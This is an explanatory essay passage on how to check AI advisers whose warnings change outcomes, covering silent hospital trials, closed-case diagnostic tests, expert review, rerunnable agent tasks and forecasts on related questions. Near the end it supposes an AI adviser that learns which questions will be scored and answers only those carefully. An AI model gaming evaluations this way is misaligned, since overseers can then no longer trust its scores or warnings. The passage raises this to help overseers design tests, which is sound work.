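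In a silent trial, a system makes predictions on live cases but shows them to no one who could act on them. It has to take place before launch, while staff don't yet have to respond to the system's warnings. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model tested there uses ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. It predicts which kidneys will need surgery and which will recover without it.

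From August to December 2020, doctors treated the infants as usual while a separate research team recorded the predictions. The model's AUC was 0.90 on past images but 0.50, no better than chance, on the 523 kidneys in the trial. It flagged every one of those kidneys at the chosen threshold.

If doctors had been acting on the predictions, successful treatment might have caused the drop. But the doctors hadn't seen them, so the problem had to be in the model or the data. The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the affected kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the model had learned from JPEG images, while the new ones included PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of images and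 ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where its AUC was 0.91.

The results also show how many false alarms to expect. In the second trial, 75 kidneys were obstructed and 636 were not. With a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%, the model would have flagged about 73 of the obstructed kidneys and 293 of the others, so only one warning in five would have been correct. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists the expected number of alerts among the things a hospital can learn this way before staff have to handle them.

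But "correct" here depends on what surgeons did, because a kidney counted as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. If a surgeon operated on a kidney that would have recovered, a false alarm from the model would count as a success. A silent trial removes the model's influence on the outcome, but not the influence of doctors or other systems. For example, when the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model ran silently, live alerts from the second version could still change the outcomes used to judge the first.

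### When the silence has to end

The result of a silent trial starts to become outdated when doctors see the predictions. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* explains that a model that triggers action becomes part of an intervention. In the earlier example with 200 patients, the AUC would drop from 0.71 in a silent trial to 0.54 once doctors treated everyone the model flagged.

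The AUC from the silent trial would still be the better guide to how well the model ranks untreated risk, but only until something else changed. If the hospital bought new ultrasound machines a year later and their images made the model less accurate again, its AUC would fall, and the hospital could no longer rule out successful treatment as the reason. It couldn't easily repeat the silent trial, because by then doctors would depend on the warnings.

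Silent trials also raise an ethical problem, because someone in the hospital may have a prediction that a child is in danger while the child's doctor doesn't know about it. Withholding predictions is easier to defend at the start, when nobody knows whether they are accurate on live cases, than after evidence accumulates that they are. Suppose a silent system flags 20 patients a week, and after a month it is clear that half of them go on to have a bad outcome. If doctors know that treatment prevents four in five of these outcomes, each further week of silence would allow about eight preventable bad outcomes.

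The researchers can decide in advance which results would end the trial. They can also store the predictions unread until the outcomes are known, so that nobody knowingly ignores a danger, but this doesn't make the patients any safer. Or they can tell doctors about only the most alarming predictions. That protects those patients, but the researchers can't then see what would have happened without treatment in the group that matters most. How long a hospital can wait depends on the disease. Infants with hydronephrosis typically have an ultrasound every three to six months, so their doctors get other chances to notice a problem, while a patient heading for septic shock may have only hours.

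*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes an easier case. For six months in 2024, a model predicted how long children with heart conditions would stay in hospital, and the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them. This silent trial covered 1,052 admissions, each with an outcome to check. Rare events are harder to test this way. If a hospital sees two cases of a complication a year, a six-month trial will contain one on average, far too few to estimate a miss rate. *AI as an intervention* suggests that silent trials can instead measure an earlier outcome correlated with the one of interest. This provides more data, but the overseer has to trust the correlation.

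Practice varies, and *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for running these trials in health care. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write such guidelines, wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

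### Cases that are already closed

Researchers can test advice on cases that ended years ago, because the advice can't change what happened. They can present the same case to any number of advisers, and a wrong answer harms nobody. In October 2026, Microsoft published a large test of this kind in the journal *Science* and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The test compared doctors with MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model simulates a panel of physicians who debate each step.

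*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), explains the method. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. The doctor or AI first sees two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. One language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and releases only the findings requested. Another model compares the final answer with the published diagnosis.

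MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases. Generalist doctors were right in 36% when they could use textbooks and the internet, and in 22% when they couldn't, according to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네* (박, 2026). On cases from a US emergency department, the system was right in 80% and doctors in 47%. The report also includes the criticism that specialists or whole teams would normally handle cases as hard as the journal's.

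An AI can do well on published cases because they were in its training data. Nori and colleagues therefore kept the 56 most recent cases out of development. Many of these cases were published after the models' training data ended.

Closed cases work better for testing diagnoses than warnings, because the disease was present before anyone gave advice, whereas the outcome was recorded after doctors had tried to prevent harm. If timely treatment prevented a patient's shock, an AI that correctly warned of it would be marked wrong. On the Pittsburgh pneumonia records, an AI that rated asthma patients as low-risk would score well, because intensive treatment had lowered their death rate.

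Earlier decisions also determine what information a file contains. In pilot studies, doctors and AI systems often requested tests that the published cases didn't mention. The gatekeeper first replied that the result was unavailable, which hinted that the request was misguided. Nori and colleagues then had it invent realistic results that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians who checked 508 of its replies flagged only eight as possible problems, and none of the eight gave the diagnosis away. But the gatekeeper has access to the published diagnosis, so the results it invents will tend to agree with that diagnosis. If the original doctors overlooked a second disease, a simulated test is unlikely to reveal it.

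Each of the journal's cases also has a diagnosis to find, so they can't show how often the system would suspect serious disease in a healthy person. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish what would happen to patients. The researchers plan to test the system next on patients in emergency waiting rooms in Boston, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

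### Asking experts whether a warning was justified

Experts can judge whether a warning was reasonable by reading the patient's file as it stood at the time, even when treatment has changed the outcome. The overseer should hide everything that happened later from them, because a warning can look excessive to someone who knows that the patient recovered. Including cases without a warning also helps, because the experts then can't guess what the adviser thought.

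The usual measure of agreement between reviewers is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When Microsoft's physicians checked the automated judge in the diagnostic study, kappa was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. The physicians disagreed with the judge on five of 112 diagnoses, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

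Those physicians had a published answer in front of them. Judging whether care was good is harder without one. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports on the use of AI Consult at Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Kenya. The tool uses a language model to check clinicians' notes and advise them. A panel of physicians reviewed patient visits, and their agreement was "fair but not excellent", even though they had shared examples, training for the task and regular office hours for questions.

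Modest agreement doesn't have to mean that reviewers are bad at the job. Suppose half of an adviser's warnings are justified and each reviewer independently judges 80% of them correctly. Two reviewers then agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the warnings. Chance alone would give 50%, so kappa is only 0.36. Errors of this size do blur the difference between good and bad advisers, as they would for advisers A and B from the first example:

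| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| True precision | 50% | 25% |
| Warnings that one reviewer calls justified | 50% | 35% |
| Warnings that most of three reviewers call justified | 50% | 30% |

Adding reviewers cancels out independent mistakes but not shared ones. If all the reviewers learned the same wrong rule in medical school, they will agree with each other and with any AI that learned the rule from their textbooks.

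This makes one of the Penda results hard to interpret. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, filled in the same review form and agreed with the physicians more than the physicians agreed with each other. The models may just have made fewer random errors. In the example above, two ordinary reviewers would agree on 68% of warnings, but a rater who is right 90% of the time would agree with an ordinary reviewer on 74%. The models could also have reproduced errors that the physicians shared.

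The models' ratings also showed a larger benefit from AI Consult than the physicians' ratings did. The study suggests this may be because clinicians using the tool learned to write notes that a language model rates highly. If so, the advice changed the evidence as well as the care, and expert review isn't fully protected from the problem it is meant to solve. The study proposes using AI ratings on a large scale only after checking them against physicians' ratings on some of the cases.

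### Evidence that survives the intervention

Some interventions leave evidence of the danger intact. A blood sample drawn before the first dose of antibiotics can still reveal an infection after the patient has recovered. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* describes a model that predicts whether a genetic test used by blood specialists will find a disease-causing mutation. Likewise, the prediction can't change the DNA in the sample. The model separated positive from negative results about as well as expert hematologists did, although it had less information about each patient.

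The test checks predictions only for patients who are tested. If doctors ordered it only when the model expected a positive result, they would not find the cases the model missed.

Machines offer more opportunities for testing because mechanics can examine the parts they replace. Suppose they replace 100 bearings because a system warns that they will fail before the next routine inspection, and 60 of the old bearings turn out to be cracked. If bearings of this type fail only after cracking, and a new crack could not cause a failure before the inspection, the other 40 warnings were false. The precision is then at most 60%. It could be much lower, because many of the cracked bearings might have lasted until the inspection. Engineers can narrow the range by running the old bearings on a test rig until they break, if the rig reproduces normal loads.

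Overdiagnosis was so hard to measure in the Swedish screening trial because doctors can't leave a cancer untreated to see whether it causes harm. The evidence that remains after someone acts on a warning is most useful when the visible damage would lead to the predicted harm through a few well-understood steps.

### Running the same task again

Software tasks can sometimes be repeated from the same starting point, which gives an overseer the outcomes both with and without the advice. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, use this to train an adviser. Their method, Caddie, involves two language models. One is an agent that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching for the answer to a question. The other reads what the agent has done so far and gives it advice. Training works as follows:

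1. The agent begins a task, and the program saves its position at a randomly chosen step.
2. The adviser writes 16 pieces of advice for that position.
3. The agent continues from the saved position to the end of the task, once with each piece of advice.
4. A piece of advice scores 1 if the agent then succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training makes the adviser more likely to give advice that scored above the average of the 16.

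Nobody has to judge whether the advice sounds sensible. The agent doesn't change during training, so any improvement comes from the advice. A single continuation is a noisy measure because the agent may succeed or fail by luck. However, using five continuations for each piece of advice led to similar final performance.

Polezhaev and colleagues then let the agent decide when to ask for help, up to three times per task, and compared its success with and without access to the adviser:

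| Task | Success without advice | Success with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with 20 passages supplied | 21.6% | 46.9% |
| Questions that require searching Wikipedia | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Chores in a simulated household | 23.8% | 49.7% |

The same comparison also reveals harmful advice. On questions with supplied passages, Kimi K3, a much larger model, answered 38.6% correctly on its own but only 30.2% with advice from an untrained copy of itself. One of the trained advisers lowered another agent's success rate at web research from 48.8% to 44.5%. In ordinary records, these failures would look like tasks that were too hard for the advice to help.

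Polezhaev and colleagues warn that success rates after a request for help don't isolate the effect of the advice, because the tasks on which the agent asked may differ from the rest. The table avoids this selection problem because it includes every attempt, whether or not the agent asked.

Rerunning a task can also reveal unnecessary advice, which is rarely possible from the outcome of a heeded warning alone. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, ran an agent on each training task under several strategies, including one that added nothing to its instructions. If no strategy did better than adding nothing, the adviser learned to give no advice. On 500 new shopping tasks, the adviser raised the agent's success rate from 3.8% to 23.2%.

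*ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of sound advice that has no effect. An agent already searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identification number. Detailed advice about searching would be correct but useless, while advice to look up the number would prevent a failed booking. To find ineffective advice without rerunning the agent, the adviser model calculates how likely the agent's recorded response was with and without the advice. A small difference suggests that the advice changed little. This takes less computation than Caddie's approach, but it relies on the adviser model's estimate of how the agent behaves and doesn't show whether a change was for the better.

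Caddie works only where a program can restore the same state of the environment for every continuation. Nobody can return a patient to the hour before treatment, or return a bank to the morning before a run and make its depositors forget the warning. Even a software agent's task can't be repeated from the same state once the agent has sent a real payment. An overseer could rerun a simulated patient instead, but the answer would depend on the simulator's assumptions about untreated risk. Chatbot ratings based on simulated hindsight also depend on the simulator's assumptions.

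### Forecasts that the advice can't affect

An overseer can also test an adviser on related questions whose answers don't depend on how people respond to its warnings. A system that warns of floods can forecast rainfall, and a hospital system can predict the results of blood samples already in the laboratory. The overseer can score these forecasts against the actual outcomes. They also provide far more data, since a system that warns of a flood once in ten years can forecast rain every day.

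The method assumes that skill on the related questions carries over to the warnings. To see how this can fail, suppose that a town floods only if extreme rain comes and its levee, the bank that holds back the river, gives way:

risk of flood = chance of extreme rain × chance that the levee fails in such rain.

If the true chance of rain is 40% and the true chance that the levee would then fail is 50%, the risk is 20%. An adviser that is right about the rain but puts the levee's chance of failure at 90% will report a risk of 36%. Its rainfall forecasts could be perfect for decades without revealing the mistake.

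The overseer could test more of the steps that lead to the warning by asking for forecasts of the river's height and of the water pressure that sensors measure inside the levee. The final step, predicting that the levee will fail, would still be untested because the town will reinforce the levee whenever the adviser says it is about to fail.

An AI adviser might learn which questions will be scored and answer only those carefully. Asking scored and unscored questions in the same form makes this harder, but a capable model may still distinguish them, since nobody can check a claim about a levee that the town has already reinforced. Poor results on related questions are therefore more informative than good ones. If the adviser forecasts a 40% chance of extreme rain and such rain follows only 10% of the time, flood warnings based on those forecasts use a rain probability that is four times too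 high. They can be accurate only if the adviser's errors about the levee offset this one.
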